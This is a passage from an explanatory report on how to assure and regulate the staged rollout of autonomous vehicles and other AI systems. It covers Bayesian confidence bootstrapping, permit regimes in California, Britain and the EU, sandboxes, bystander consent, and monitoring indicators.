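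Bishop and his co-authors call the general approach "confidence bootstrapping", because a little initial confidence permits a little operation, which supports more confidence and then more operation. They calculate how much P it takes to justify steps of different sizes:

| Length of next stage, relative to all past operation | P needed for a 95% chance of no accident | P needed for a 99% chance |
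|---|---|---|
| 0.04 times | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 times | 50% | 86% |
| 1 time (doubling the total) | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 95% | 99% |

At a 95 percent standard, an assessor with a P of 50 percent can allow a stage a fifth as long as the record so far, and one with a P of 90 percent can allow a stage about three times as long as the record. In the bottom row, an assessor who wants to go a hundred times beyond the record needs almost as much confidence beforehand as they hope to have afterwards, so the record adds almost nothing.

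A regulator still has to decide whether 97.4 percent is good enough. It leaves up to a one in 38 chance of an accident in the next stage, which might be acceptable if the accidents are dented bumpers but not if they are deaths. The figure also covers only the next stage, not the shuttle's whole life.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies conservative Bayesian inference to the accident rate. Suppose a manufacturer aims for a vehicle a hundred times safer than human drivers, and assessors start out 90 percent confident that it has succeeded. To become 95 percent confident that the vehicle is at least as safe as humans, they need 69 million miles without a death, instead of the 275 million that the classical calculation requires. Odds of nine to one (90 percent) have to rise to nineteen to one (95 percent), which is only a factor of 2.1. If the assessors start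 at 10 percent, the odds have to improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, more than the classical calculation requires.

A death weakens such an argument much more than one might think. After one death, supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes roughly a billion miles with standard priors, but 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even with the 90 percent starting point. The conservative assessor has to consider that a vehicle that met its goal might almost never kill anyone, which makes the death strong evidence that the vehicle missed its goal.

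### From kilometers to months

Permits usually run for months or years, and a growing fleet uses up its permitted distance faster each month. Bishop and colleagues therefore convert that distance into a "confidence horizon", the time until the accumulated risk of an accident exceeds the level the authority has accepted.

In the main example, P is 92 percent and the authority wants a 95 percent chance of no accident, which allows five times as much further operation as has already taken place. A fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months can run for ten more. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, the fleet can run for only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the time already elapsed, which is about seventeen more months after one safe year.

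A sudden expansion shortens the horizon further. For five vehicles that have worked safely in a mine for two years, the horizon is another ten years if the fleet stays the same size. If the owner adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months before it starts to recover. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it at or above 15.4 months. The owner can control some of the risk without learning anything new about the vehicles, because the growth rate determines how long people have to notice trouble.

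All of this depends on P, the probability that the automated functions practically never cause an accident. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial P is plausible for a truck in a mine or a crane in a factory, where a simple safety monitor might cover every hazard. They do not expect one for cars sold to the public, so for cars they replace "never" with "more rarely than some very low rate". This works if the planned distance is short enough that accidents at that rate would add almost no risk.

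Suppose a developer is 80 percent confident that its test cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometers, and wants a 90 percent chance of no accident. It may then plan to drive three times the distance already driven. It could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those thirteen vehicle-months would allow another 39, so the nine cars could continue for 4.3 more months. The factor of three is an approximation that holds for about the first hundred vehicle-months if each car drives 10,000 kilometers a month. Beyond that, the method stops being useful unless the developer has better evidence, perhaps from simulation or further analysis.

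The simple form of the argument assumes that the automated functions never cause accidents, so it no longer holds once they cause one. Bishop and colleagues think that rejecting the argument is right early on, because a car that is supposed to crash once in 100 million kilometers should not crash in its first 100,000. Later, this becomes too harsh, because even a car that meets such a target has a 10 percent chance of an accident within its first ten million kilometers and an even chance within about 70 million. They leave for further research the period when a fleet has had a few accidents, but too few for ordinary statistics.

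### Where prior confidence comes from

Because P matters so much, assessors need a defensible way to choose it, and it is tempting to pick a number that gives the desired answer.

A developer's track record adds less confidence than one would hope. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n earlier products of the same process all met their targets, and there is no other evidence, the expected probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company with five successful shuttles, that is 6/7, or 86 percent. But someone must first establish that the five shuttles met their targets, which takes a great deal of driving. The sixth must also resemble the others in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between pieces of software.

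As Bloomfield and Rushby argue, most of the confidence therefore has to come from the design, and testing can only make a strong prior somewhat stronger. For the shuttle, a high P would have to be justified by the simple systems around the pedestrian detector, such as a speed limiter or a laser scanner that stops the shuttle before any obstacle. That justification weakens if the operator raises the speed or moves to streets where the scanner would stop the shuttle every few meters.

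Even a well-argued P can be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where assessments made before operation proved badly wrong. Their earlier paper describes two spaceflight systems that experts had developed and checked at great expense. The early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

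Strigini (2025) worked out what such doubt does to a safety claim. Suppose that analysis supports a failure probability of one in ten million per mission, but that there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred. The probability of failure on the next mission is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about one in a thousand. The doubt accounts for practically all of it. Polishing the main argument until it supports one in a billion would change nothing, while a fallback argument would help a lot. If other facts about the system show that it fails at most once in 10,000 missions even when the main analysis is wrong, the total drops to about one in 100,000. Safe operation under strict monitoring also helps, because it makes the one-in-a-hundred possibility less and less believable. For staged release this is an encouraging result. Early stages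 cannot confirm one in ten million, but a few hundred uneventful missions can largely rule out one in a hundred.

The limits that Littlewood and Strigini described depend on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they objected that others had often quoted the limits as fixed numbers. Cheap computing had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but these tests raised other doubts, such as whether the program that marks each simulated result as right or wrong is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini still found their basic message valid. When no one can show that a system meets a requirement, they saw three honest options: deploy it with limited confidence, do not deploy it, or accept a less strict requirement for the start of its life as an openly political decision about risk.

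### When the test data are in doubt

The pedestrian detector fails far more often than the whole shuttle has accidents, so testing can produce enough failures to estimate its failure rate. Suppose it must find a pedestrian in at least 98 percent of cases, and it fails 200 of 40,000 tests. Its measured success rate is 99.5 percent, and with so many tests the statistical error is tiny. The main uncertainty is whether the test images represent the shuttle's route.

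Subjective logic can include this doubt in the calculation. It represents an opinion as amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. Herd et al. (2024) use it to work out how uncertainty about a system's assumptions carries over to its safety guarantees, using the example of a traffic-sign classifier.

For the pedestrian detector, the test results alone give a belief of about 0.995, a disbelief of 0.005 and almost no uncertainty. Suppose the engineers compare the images with the route and trust the data to a degree of 0.985. They multiply belief and disbelief by that figure and move the remainder to uncertainty, which gives a belief of 0.98003, a disbelief of 0.00492 and an uncertainty of 0.01505. If they split the uncertainty evenly between success and failure, the expected success rate is 98.76 percent, so the detector still seems to pass.

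But that is an average, and a safety case needs a figure that the true rate is unlikely to fall below. Under the usual conversion, an opinion with this much uncertainty carries about as much weight as 131 tests, so a small distrust of the data removes nearly all the value of the 40,000 tests. The 95 percent lower bound is then roughly 96.9 percent, below the target.

More images from the same source would not change the bound, but raising the trust figure from 0.985 to 0.995 would lift it to about 98.4 percent, and the detector would pass. The engineers should therefore spend their money on a smaller set of pictures from the actual streets, chosen to check whether the large set is representative. The method's weak point is that nobody can measure the trust figure as they can measure a pass rate, so a developer who wants to pass can argue for a figure one percentage point higher. The calculation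 at least states that judgment explicitly, so a reviewer can challenge it.

### Assumptions that fail on the road

Every result so far assumes that the same vehicle repeats the same kind of kilometer and that somebody records each accident. Real operation differs from this in at least four ways.

**The vehicle changes.** If the developers replace the detector, the strict approach is to reset n to zero unless they can show that the new version is no worse. For most consumer vehicles, Bishop and colleagues expect the simple model to hold only during the short periods between upgrades.

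**Not all kilometers are driven in the same conditions.** If shuttles have driven a million safe kilometers by day and none by night, n is zero for a night service. The formulas therefore fit a stage that adds more shuttles on the same streets much better than one that adds new streets. Even on a varied route, a single shuttle may not meet all the conditions that a fleet would.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many further miles a vehicle needs when it moves to a second city. Suppose that a vehicle with the strong prior described earlier has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and that the manufacturer wants to make the same claim for a second city. If assessors are 99 percent confident that the vehicle will be no more dangerous there, it needs about 19 million further miles in the second city. If they are 80 percent confident, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed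 in the first. Information about the first city should not make the second harder to assess, but the second can need more miles because its assessment starts from a weaker belief. Assessors began in the first city with 90 percent confidence that the vehicle had met its goal, whereas in the second they believe only that it is probably no more dangerous than in the first.

*CUBICS* estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of driving situation and updates it as evidence arrives, partly because mileage alone cannot demonstrate that catastrophic failures are rare. Separate estimates prevent good results in easy conditions from hiding poor performance in hard ones. They also leave less evidence for each estimate, since a fleet that has driven a million kilometers may have driven only 2,000 of them in heavy rain.

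**The record is incomplete.** If only half of all accidents reach the operator, a clean record has to be twice as long to support the same claim, 6D instead of 3D. Missing detail is harder to correct for. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either lets a vehicle continue or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by letting a dangerous maneuver go ahead. A log that gives only a total, such as four failures in 50,000 decisions, does not distinguish between the two, even though the first might only startle passengers and the second could lead to a near-collision.

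Salako and Muhammad find that using such a log can lead an assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when every assumption leans toward pessimism. Zhao and colleagues had given a related warning that the most pessimistic prior for one question, such as the expected accident rate, can be too optimistic for another, such as the chance that the rate exceeds a limit.

When the monitor brakes and no crash follows, analysts cannot tell from the outcome alone whether braking was necessary, so they have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. These reconstructions depend on a model of how other road users behave, and may be wrong.

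**Failures come in clusters.** If low sun blinds the camera for ten minutes, every crossing in that time is at risk, and a thousand frames of one pedestrian amount to far fewer than a thousand separate tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to such cases by adding a second unknown, the probability of a failure immediately after another failure. Bishop and colleagues think independence is a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare and each trial is a whole trip. It is much less plausible for consecutive camera frames, which give developers their largest sample sizes.

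### Extrapolating rare failures of language models

A language model may receive more requests in a day than its developers could try in months of testing, so a failure too rare to appear in any test can still happen to many users. If 100,000 test requests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, based on those tests alone, is about one in 33,000. At ten million requests a day, that would allow up to about 300 failures daily.

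Language models can provide evidence that cars cannot, because they generate text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Developers can sometimes use these probabilities to estimate how likely a request is to produce a harmful answer, even if the answer never appears. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses this estimate, called the elicitation probability, to forecast how risk grows with the scale of deployment. A probability for each test request gives developers far more information than a pass.

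The forecast focuses on the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, meaning those most likely to produce a harmful answer. It relies on extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with the size of the sample. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst request among 100 has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst among 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the worst among 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the worst among a million requests will have a one in 100 chance. Developers could make this forecast before any test had produced a harmful answer.

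The forecast depends on the trend continuing. The test requests have to resemble what users will send, and the sample has to reach far enough into the extremes for the fitted curve to apply. If users discover a new way of phrasing dangerous questions, the forecast no longer covers their requests, because they come from a different population. The paper proposes drawing test requests from past usage or small beta tests, and revising the forecast as new requests come in. A small first release of a language model can then provide a measured slope for estimating the risk of a much larger release, which is harder to do for the shuttle.

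Developers also search for rare failures directly, by optimizing requests until the model misbehaves. This search can find failures too contrived for any user to trigger, and it can miss failures caused by kinds of requests it doesn't explore. It gives developers examples to fix, but no estimate of how often users will run into the failures it missed.

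## Setting the limits of the first release

The calculations for later stages start from a record of safe operation, but whoever approves the first stage has no such record. For a machine like the business-park shuttle, there may be no suitable standard either. Burton and McDermid describe three choices for a regulator in this position: restrict the system until existing standards fit it, accept other measures that make it equally safe, or prohibit it.

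### Restrict, accept an equivalent, or prohibit

The regulator could require a fence along the shuttle's route, making its surroundings as controlled as a driverless train's. An independent assessor could then check the shuttle against published standards. Everyone would know what to expect, and courts could treat the standards as the minimum of good practice. But a fenced shuttle is less useful, and engineers would learn almost nothing from it about pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans.

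A regulator can also restrict the task instead of the place. In September 2026, Uber began offering rides in London in cars that run on software from the British company Wayve. According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, so the law requires a human driver, and no one had yet used the new permit route for driverless services. Having a licensed driver at the wheel let the companies operate under rules written for ordinary cabs.

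The second choice is to accept equivalent measures. The manufacturer argues in a safety case that its system is as safe as existing standards would make it, even though none of them covers it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has taken this route for automated driving. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* acknowledges that no overarching safety standard exists, so manufacturers must explain which standards and methods they applied and how their evidence supports their case. Such rules don't need rewriting for every new sensor. They also leave the work to the people who know the system best, but those people have the most to gain from approval.

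The regulator therefore needs staff who can find flaws in a safety argument. California asks for a description of the safety case instead of all the evidence, which may be too technical and extensive to submit, and the department may consult outside experts. This keeps the review manageable, but a reviewer who reads only a description may not learn that the test images contained hardly any children. Burton and McDermid expect some assurance uncertainty to remain under this option, and want regulators to compensate for it through deployment conditions and later monitoring.

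If no standard applies and nobody can justify an equivalent, Burton and McDermid would prohibit the system. They admit that this may seem draconian, but note that regulators in other fields have started from prohibition, though the trend is now toward more flexible approaches. The case for a ban is strongest when a single failure could do enormous or irreversible harm, or when nobody could recall the system. A ban also gives up whatever good the system would have done, such as preventing crashes in the case of a safe vehicle.

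Regulators can combine these choices. The January 2026 draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) begins by forbidding vehicles to drive themselves on public roads except as the law and the regulations permit. Exceptions are granted for limited uses on the basis of a safety case. This seems the most sensible arrangement for a system that no standard fits, because a delayed review doesn't leave the public less protected.

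### What the first permit has to settle

The permit needs a claim that someone could show to be false. "The shuttle is safe" does not qualify, partly because people mean different things by "safe". Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, find that German rules for automated vehicles are inconsistent about whether safety means "no risk at all" or "safe enough", which leaves developers unsure what they have to prove. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act uses a comparison, requiring its safety principles to aim both for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for safer roads overall.

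Comparing a shuttle with human drivers can hide risks to particular groups, because the shuttle could injure fewer people overall and still fail to detect wheelchair users more often. Burton and McDermid doubt that regulators can ethically treat human errors and systematic machine errors as interchangeable, and they want criteria for particular scenarios as well as an overall rate. The claim for the shuttle might set one limit for all injuries and require separate evidence for children, wheelchair users and cyclists.

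The operating limits should be observable and enforceable. A limit such as "no service when visibility falls below 100 meters" can be built into the software, whereas people can disagree about what counts as "good weather." The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the approved limits. Manufacturers must also list common conditions that the vehicles cannot handle reliably, such as fog, black ice or construction zones.

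To decide how many people to expose, the regulator can ask what would happen if the safety case were wrong. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shuttle's case is badly mistaken, but that its low speed and its attendant would even then keep injuries to one per 100,000 kilometers. Otherwise it meets its target of one per ten million. The chance of at least one injury over D kilometers is then

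0.1 × (1 − e^(−D/100,000)) + 0.9 × (1 − e^(−D/10,000,000))

One shuttle covers about 58,000 kilometers in two years, which gives a 5 percent chance. Ten shuttles would cover that distance in ten weeks. A stricter regulator might want the 5 percent limit to hold even if the safety case is wrong, which would allow only about 5,100 kilometers, or two months with one shuttle. These figures are invented, but a permit that specifies the streets and not the number of vehicles does not limit this risk.

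London's first stage is limited in nearly the opposite way from the shuttle's. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that the city's transport authority approved up to 15 cars for one year, and that they may drive anywhere in London except its airports. The cars meet a huge variety of situations, so the engineers can learn a great deal, but the driver provides almost all the protection.

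The safety of a first release depends on the quality of its fallback. Burton and McDermid say that to override a machine effectively, people need to understand its limits and the consequences of acting, and they need enough time, a source of information other than the machine, and the ability to carry out the action. Burton and McDermid also suggest regular rehearsals, because someone who has not had to press the stop button for a year may be slow to press it. A driverless vehicle has to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, usually by pulling out of traffic and stopping. But a stopped vehicle can block an ambulance, so California requires companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, to direct their vehicles out of it or around it within two minutes.

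The permit should also specify what evidence is due and when. For years, California made companies report every disengagement, which is any time a person or the system switches off the automated mode. The state dropped this requirement because the count mixed cautious and routine interventions with failures and gave no meaningful insight into safety. It now requires reports of system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Burton and McDermid, however, suggested the frequency of human interventions as one leading indicator. The two positions are compatible if the operator records the reason for each intervention. A count without reasons mostly gives companies a motive to tell their drivers to intervene less.

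Finally, someone needs the power to stop the system, and preferably also the power to restrict it without stopping it. A regulator that can only suspend a system entirely will hesitate to act when the evidence is ambiguous. California's new rules let the department reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or order it to put a human back in the vehicle. The department normally gives 30 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a permit, but can act immediately when it finds an imminent hazard.

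### California's sequence of permits

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three steps that manufacturers of driverless vehicles must take in order. They test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to deploy commercially. Each step has a minimum distance on public roads, and so does any later widening:

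| Type of vehicle | Test miles before deployment | Further test miles before widening |
|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Other light vehicles | 50,000 in each testing phase | 25,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 in each testing phase | 250,000 |

A manufacturer must also describe its safety case, which has to cover hardware and software faults, weaknesses in the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. It reports its collisions over the past year, and its hard braking and other incidents. The department approves the application if it concludes from the evidence that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

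The required distances are far too short to demonstrate safety by themselves. The shuttle would probably count as a low-speed vehicle, and could complete the required 10,000 miles in under seven months. If it had no accidents in that time, the classical calculation would show with 95 percent confidence only that its accident rate is below one per 5,400 kilometers. Its target is about 1,900 times stricter. Driving the required miles can expose gross faults and unrealistic assumptions, but nearly all the assurance must come from the safety case.

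After deployment, the manufacturer must apply for a new approval before it changes the level of automation, adds a type of road or an area, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, removes a listed restriction, adds a vehicle model, or changes the days or hours of service. It must also update the safety case and drive the further test miles. This comes close to the repeated assurance that Burton and Herd require before anyone loosens a limit.

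Fleet size is not on the list. A company could grow from ten cars to a thousand on the same streets without triggering this procedure, although the total risk would rise a hundredfold. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies also answer to the state's Public Utilities Commission, so the DMV permit is not the only control. Unlike testing permits, which expire after two years, this permit stays valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so no one has to reconsider the limits at a set time.

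### Britain's pilots and the full Act

British trials with a safety driver follow a non-statutory code of practice. Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme* explains that a company operating without a safety driver needs either type approval, which certifies a vehicle design, or a special order that exempts the vehicle from the normal rules. The company also needs an official listing of the vehicle as self-driving and, if the vehicle carries passengers, a permit for an automated passenger service. Most of Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act, which creates these permits, came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

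In June 2025 the government brought commercial pilots forward by a year, ahead of the rest of the Act. In *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026), Jones Day expects the full regime to begin taking effect in late 2027. It will add authorization of vehicles against the Act's safety test, supervision of vehicles in use and investigation of incidents. The law is therefore being introduced in stages, as the vehicles are, and officials can learn from the pilots before they complete the regime.

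Regulators will learn less if the pilots' rules become permanent. The UK government's *Automated passenger services (APS) permitting scheme consultation* (2025) states that the permit regulations for the first pilots will also govern services under the full Act. This spares companies a second set of rules, but it also starts to lock in the first set, because operators will have built their services around it by the time anyone knows its faults. Each permit does expire after at most five years. Digital Policy Alert's *Government response to consultation on automated passenger services permitting scheme* describes a renewal window that opens six months before a permit expires, which gives the authority a set time to reconsider the permit's limits.

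Unlike California, Britain does not require a minimum mileage before vehicles can operate without a driver, so more depends on the judgment of the officials who review each application. They can ask for evidence that fits the route, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether officials treated two applicants alike.

### EU type approval and aviation

Under Regulation 2022/1426, European authorities approve a type of fully automated vehicle by testing it in a fixed set of scenarios and assessing its safety concept. According to Burton and McDermid, the authorities also assess whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible, and the manufacturer must report on safety in service. At first, the regulation covered only vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between hubs, and cars that park themselves. It also relied on the EU's small-series procedure, which caps passenger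 cars at 1,500 of each type per year. In an action plan for the car industry in March 2025, the European Commission announced amendments to ease these limits, beginning with automated parking. National governments still have a say in where approved vehicles may operate.

Unlike California's list of changes, the cap limits exposure while experience is scarce. But the same limit of 1,500 applies to robust and doubtful vehicles, so even a manufacturer with an excellent record cannot exceed it until the Commission changes the law for everyone.

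Aviation authorities stage their rules in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance calls for an incremental approach, in which the agency starts with lower-stakes uses and develops its methods from that experience. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. Learned AI comes first because an assessor can examine it before a flight and know that the same program will run during the flight.

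The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts systems by how much authority the AI has:

- **Level 1:** the AI assists a person, for example by pointing out traffic that a pilot may have missed.
- **Level 2:** the AI and a person work as a team, and the AI may take some decisions and actions under the person's oversight.
- **Level 3:** the AI decides and acts with a person supervising only loosely or not at all.

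The agency's 2024 guidance covers the first two levels and leaves the third for later. The agency has yet to work out what to require for level 3. An applicant has to meet more objectives as the level rises and as the consequences of a failure get worse. A thousand good flights at level 1 do not by themselves qualify an applicant for level 2. The applicant still has to show, for instance, that pilots can notice and correct a bad decision by the AI.

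This is slow, which is evidence for the worry that staged regimes fall behind technology. But an airliner carries hundreds of people who cannot get off. Aviation also already has a very safe alternative to the new system, so moving quickly has less benefit than on the roads, where human drivers kill people every day.

### What a regulatory sandbox can establish

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, usually with individual guidance and sometimes with relief from particular rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority made the idea popular when it opened one for financial firms in 2016. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. A company that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others.

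*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) argues that a sandbox lets regulators learn, permits supervised pilots and produces a documented process, but does not validate the technology or establish that deployment would be safe. If the shuttle spends six months in a sandbox, officials may discover that their reporting form is useless or that nobody knows who should call an ambulance. But they will learn very little about rare collisions, because six months of driving, in a sandbox or not, is too short to show how often they happen.

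Singh and his co-authors also propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim based on such trials can be no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. Suppose the shuttle's trial gives strong evidence about its brakes, fair evidence about how well it detects adults, and almost none about how well it detects children. The operator then has almost no support for the claim that the shuttle is safe for the public, even if the evidence looks respectable on average. It may still have good support for a claim about a site that admits only adults. Reviewers still have to judge which evidence is necessary and how strong it is.

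Companies in a sandbox also know that the regulator is watching, so they may send their best staff and clean the lens twice a day. An official who wants to rely on the results should ask which of these habits the companies will keep when they run a hundred vehicles on a limited budget.

### The dispute over learning by trial

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning by trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try a technology until its promoters have shown that it will do no harm. Showing this usually requires experience with the technology, which the rule forbids. He also argued that the same technology typically brings both dangers and safety, so a society that refuses every new danger also gives up new protections, often without noticing. Small trials in many places let people discover mistakes before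 they grow, and teach them how to cope with mistakes that nobody predicted.

He thought it sensible to prevent a danger when people can predict it well and know what to do about it. But he objected to spending heavily against dangers that people can only guess at, because this leaves them with fewer resources when a different danger arrives.

The philosopher Robert Goodin, discussing nuclear power, had already made the main objection, that trial and error is suitable only if the errors will be small and people can recognize and correct them at once. Wildavsky replied that a large system's errors are small if people try it out on a small scale. That is true of errors that grow with the number of machines, but not of dangers that appear only at scale, such as a faulty software update that stops a thousand vehicles in one evening, or of harms that take years to become visible.

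The history of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' blood, offers evidence for both sides. Smith (2022), in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, reports 56,000 recorded incidents with these pumps in the United States from 2005 to 2009, including injuries and deaths. The Food and Drug Administration then recommended more software validation and explicit safety cases, and began talking to manufacturers earlier in the design process. People did learn from the errors, but the pumps were already widespread in hospitals. A small first release with close monitoring could have taught some of the same lessons with much less harm. Trial and error needs an organized limit on the size of the trial, which a market doesn't supply by itself.

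Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, supplies such limits in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). Like Burton, he starts from the premise that some risks of a technology become known only after it is introduced, and he concludes that introducing it is in effect an experiment on society. He then adapts the principles of medical ethics into sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment, several of which describe a well-designed first stage. There must be no other reasonable way to gain the same knowledge. The people in charge must contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can, monitor what happens, and be able and willing to stop. They should also avoid locking in the technology, and scale it up deliberately to avoid large harms and learn more at each size.

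The first of these conditions rules out trying the shuttle at dusk among the public, even with an attendant on board, if a test track or a better simulation could show how it handles dusk. Van de Poel does not intend every experiment to meet every condition fully. The conditions sometimes conflict, and people have to weigh them against each other. For example, a flexible experiment is harder to explain to the people it affects than one with fixed rules.

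### Bystanders as test subjects

Critics of public trials argue that companies are conducting research on people who never agreed to take part. Medical researchers ask for consent before they test a drug on someone. Passengers in London who are assigned a self-driving Wayve car can similarly switch to an ordinary one before it arrives, but a cyclist riding beside the car can't opt out.

One common reply is that everyone on a street already bears risks from others without consenting, including from learner drivers. This reply has limited force because learner drivers are a familiar risk, society needs them if anyone is to drive, and one bad learner does not share a hidden fault with ten thousand others. A company that runs a trial also chooses to expose people partly to gather information it will profit from.

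Getting individual consent from everyone on a public street is impossible, and requiring it would give every resident a veto over any new vehicle. Van de Poel replaces individual consent with several conditions. The people exposed should be informed, have some influence over the experiment, and be able to withdraw, and democratically legitimate bodies should approve it. Vulnerable people should get extra protection or be excluded, and those who bear the hazards should share fairly in the benefits. If harm cannot be reversed, someone must compensate for it.

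Existing regimes satisfy these conditions unevenly. In Britain, according to the UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), a driverless service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of every local licensing authority in whose area it may run, so elected or publicly accountable bodies can refuse it. In California, a manufacturer must notify local authorities of the roads, dates and hours of operation, but the deployment rules do not require their consent. California does require proof that the manufacturer can pay for injuries, so bystanders there have more assurance of being compensated than of influencing the deployment.

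Letting people withdraw from a trial is the hardest condition to meet. Avoiding three streets in a business park for a few months is a burden but possible, whereas nobody can avoid fifteen cars that may turn up anywhere in London. Labels help a little, and the UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, recommends that self-driving vehicles be clearly marked. It also recommends that companies consult local communities early enough for residents to influence the times, places and speeds of a trial. It warns about trials becoming deployments without anyone deciding that they should. The centre calls for renewed safety assessments if a company removes the safety driver, adds many more vehicles or starts carrying customers, as London's service already has.

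People who feel they weren't consulted may go to court. The truckers' union sued to overturn California's new rules, which opened the state's roads to driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Days later, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). The union has jobs to protect as well as road users, but a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a say in the limits of the first stage, because a court can usually decide only whether the DMV followed the law.

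Even in a fully approved trial, the people exposed should face no more risk than they would from the vehicles they would otherwise meet, as far as anyone can tell beforehand. The operator also owes it to them to use what the trial reveals. If nobody at the shuttle company reads the logs, the residents of those three streets will have borne the risk without anyone learning from it.

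## Monitoring a deployed system and deciding whether to widen its use

Once the shuttle carries passengers, its operator can record almost anything, from camera frames to complaints, but most of that data will never affect a decision. Burton and McDermid want the operator to choose a set of risk indicators at deployment, each with a target value and a tolerance, and to refine the values as observations come in. Choosing the indicators in advance also stops the operator from waiting until the stage ends and picking the figures that look best.

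### What to measure

| What to record | Example for the shuttle | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and near misses | A cyclist swerves to avoid the shuttle | Near misses that the shuttle never detected |
| Human interventions | The attendant presses the stop button | Faults that attendants have grown used to |
| Departures from operating limits | The shuttle is still running at dusk | Limits too vague to measure |
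| Broken assumptions in the safety case | Staff skip the morning lens cleaning | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |
| Changes in the environment | A school opens beside the route | Slow changes, if engineers only compare one month with the last |

Much of this list comes from the safety case, because each assumption in the case could turn out to be false. Assumptions about people deserve particular suspicion. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mistaken assumptions about how people interact with automation often lead to breakdowns. They recommend repeating the assessment at planned points in a system's life, and between them, to pick up signs that the safety case needs revising.

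Accident counts are hard to interpret without the distance driven. American companies must report their self-driving vehicles' crashes to the federal government, but not their mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that only Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, volunteers its driverless mileage. Nobody can therefore work out how often the other companies' vehicles crash, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The definition of a crash matters as much. The institute's researchers judged that people would probably have reported only 22 percent of 736 recorded crashes to the police, so comparing all of them with police statistics would make the vehicles look far worse than they are.

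### Leading and lagging indicators

Accidents are a lagging indicator because they measure harm that has already happened. A leading indicator should rise before accidents do. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, includes both kinds in its "safety performance indicators". Each one is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. For example, the number of pedestrians a detector identifies with low confidence could be a leading indicator for the claim that it finds people early enough.

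Specialists do not always agree on whether a measurement is a leading or a lagging indicator. Burton and McDermid suggest human interventions as a possible leading indicator, but *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* classifies them as lagging. Both descriptions make sense, because when the attendant presses the button, the detector has already failed but nobody has been hurt. The usefulness of interventions as a warning therefore depends on how many errors people catch in time.

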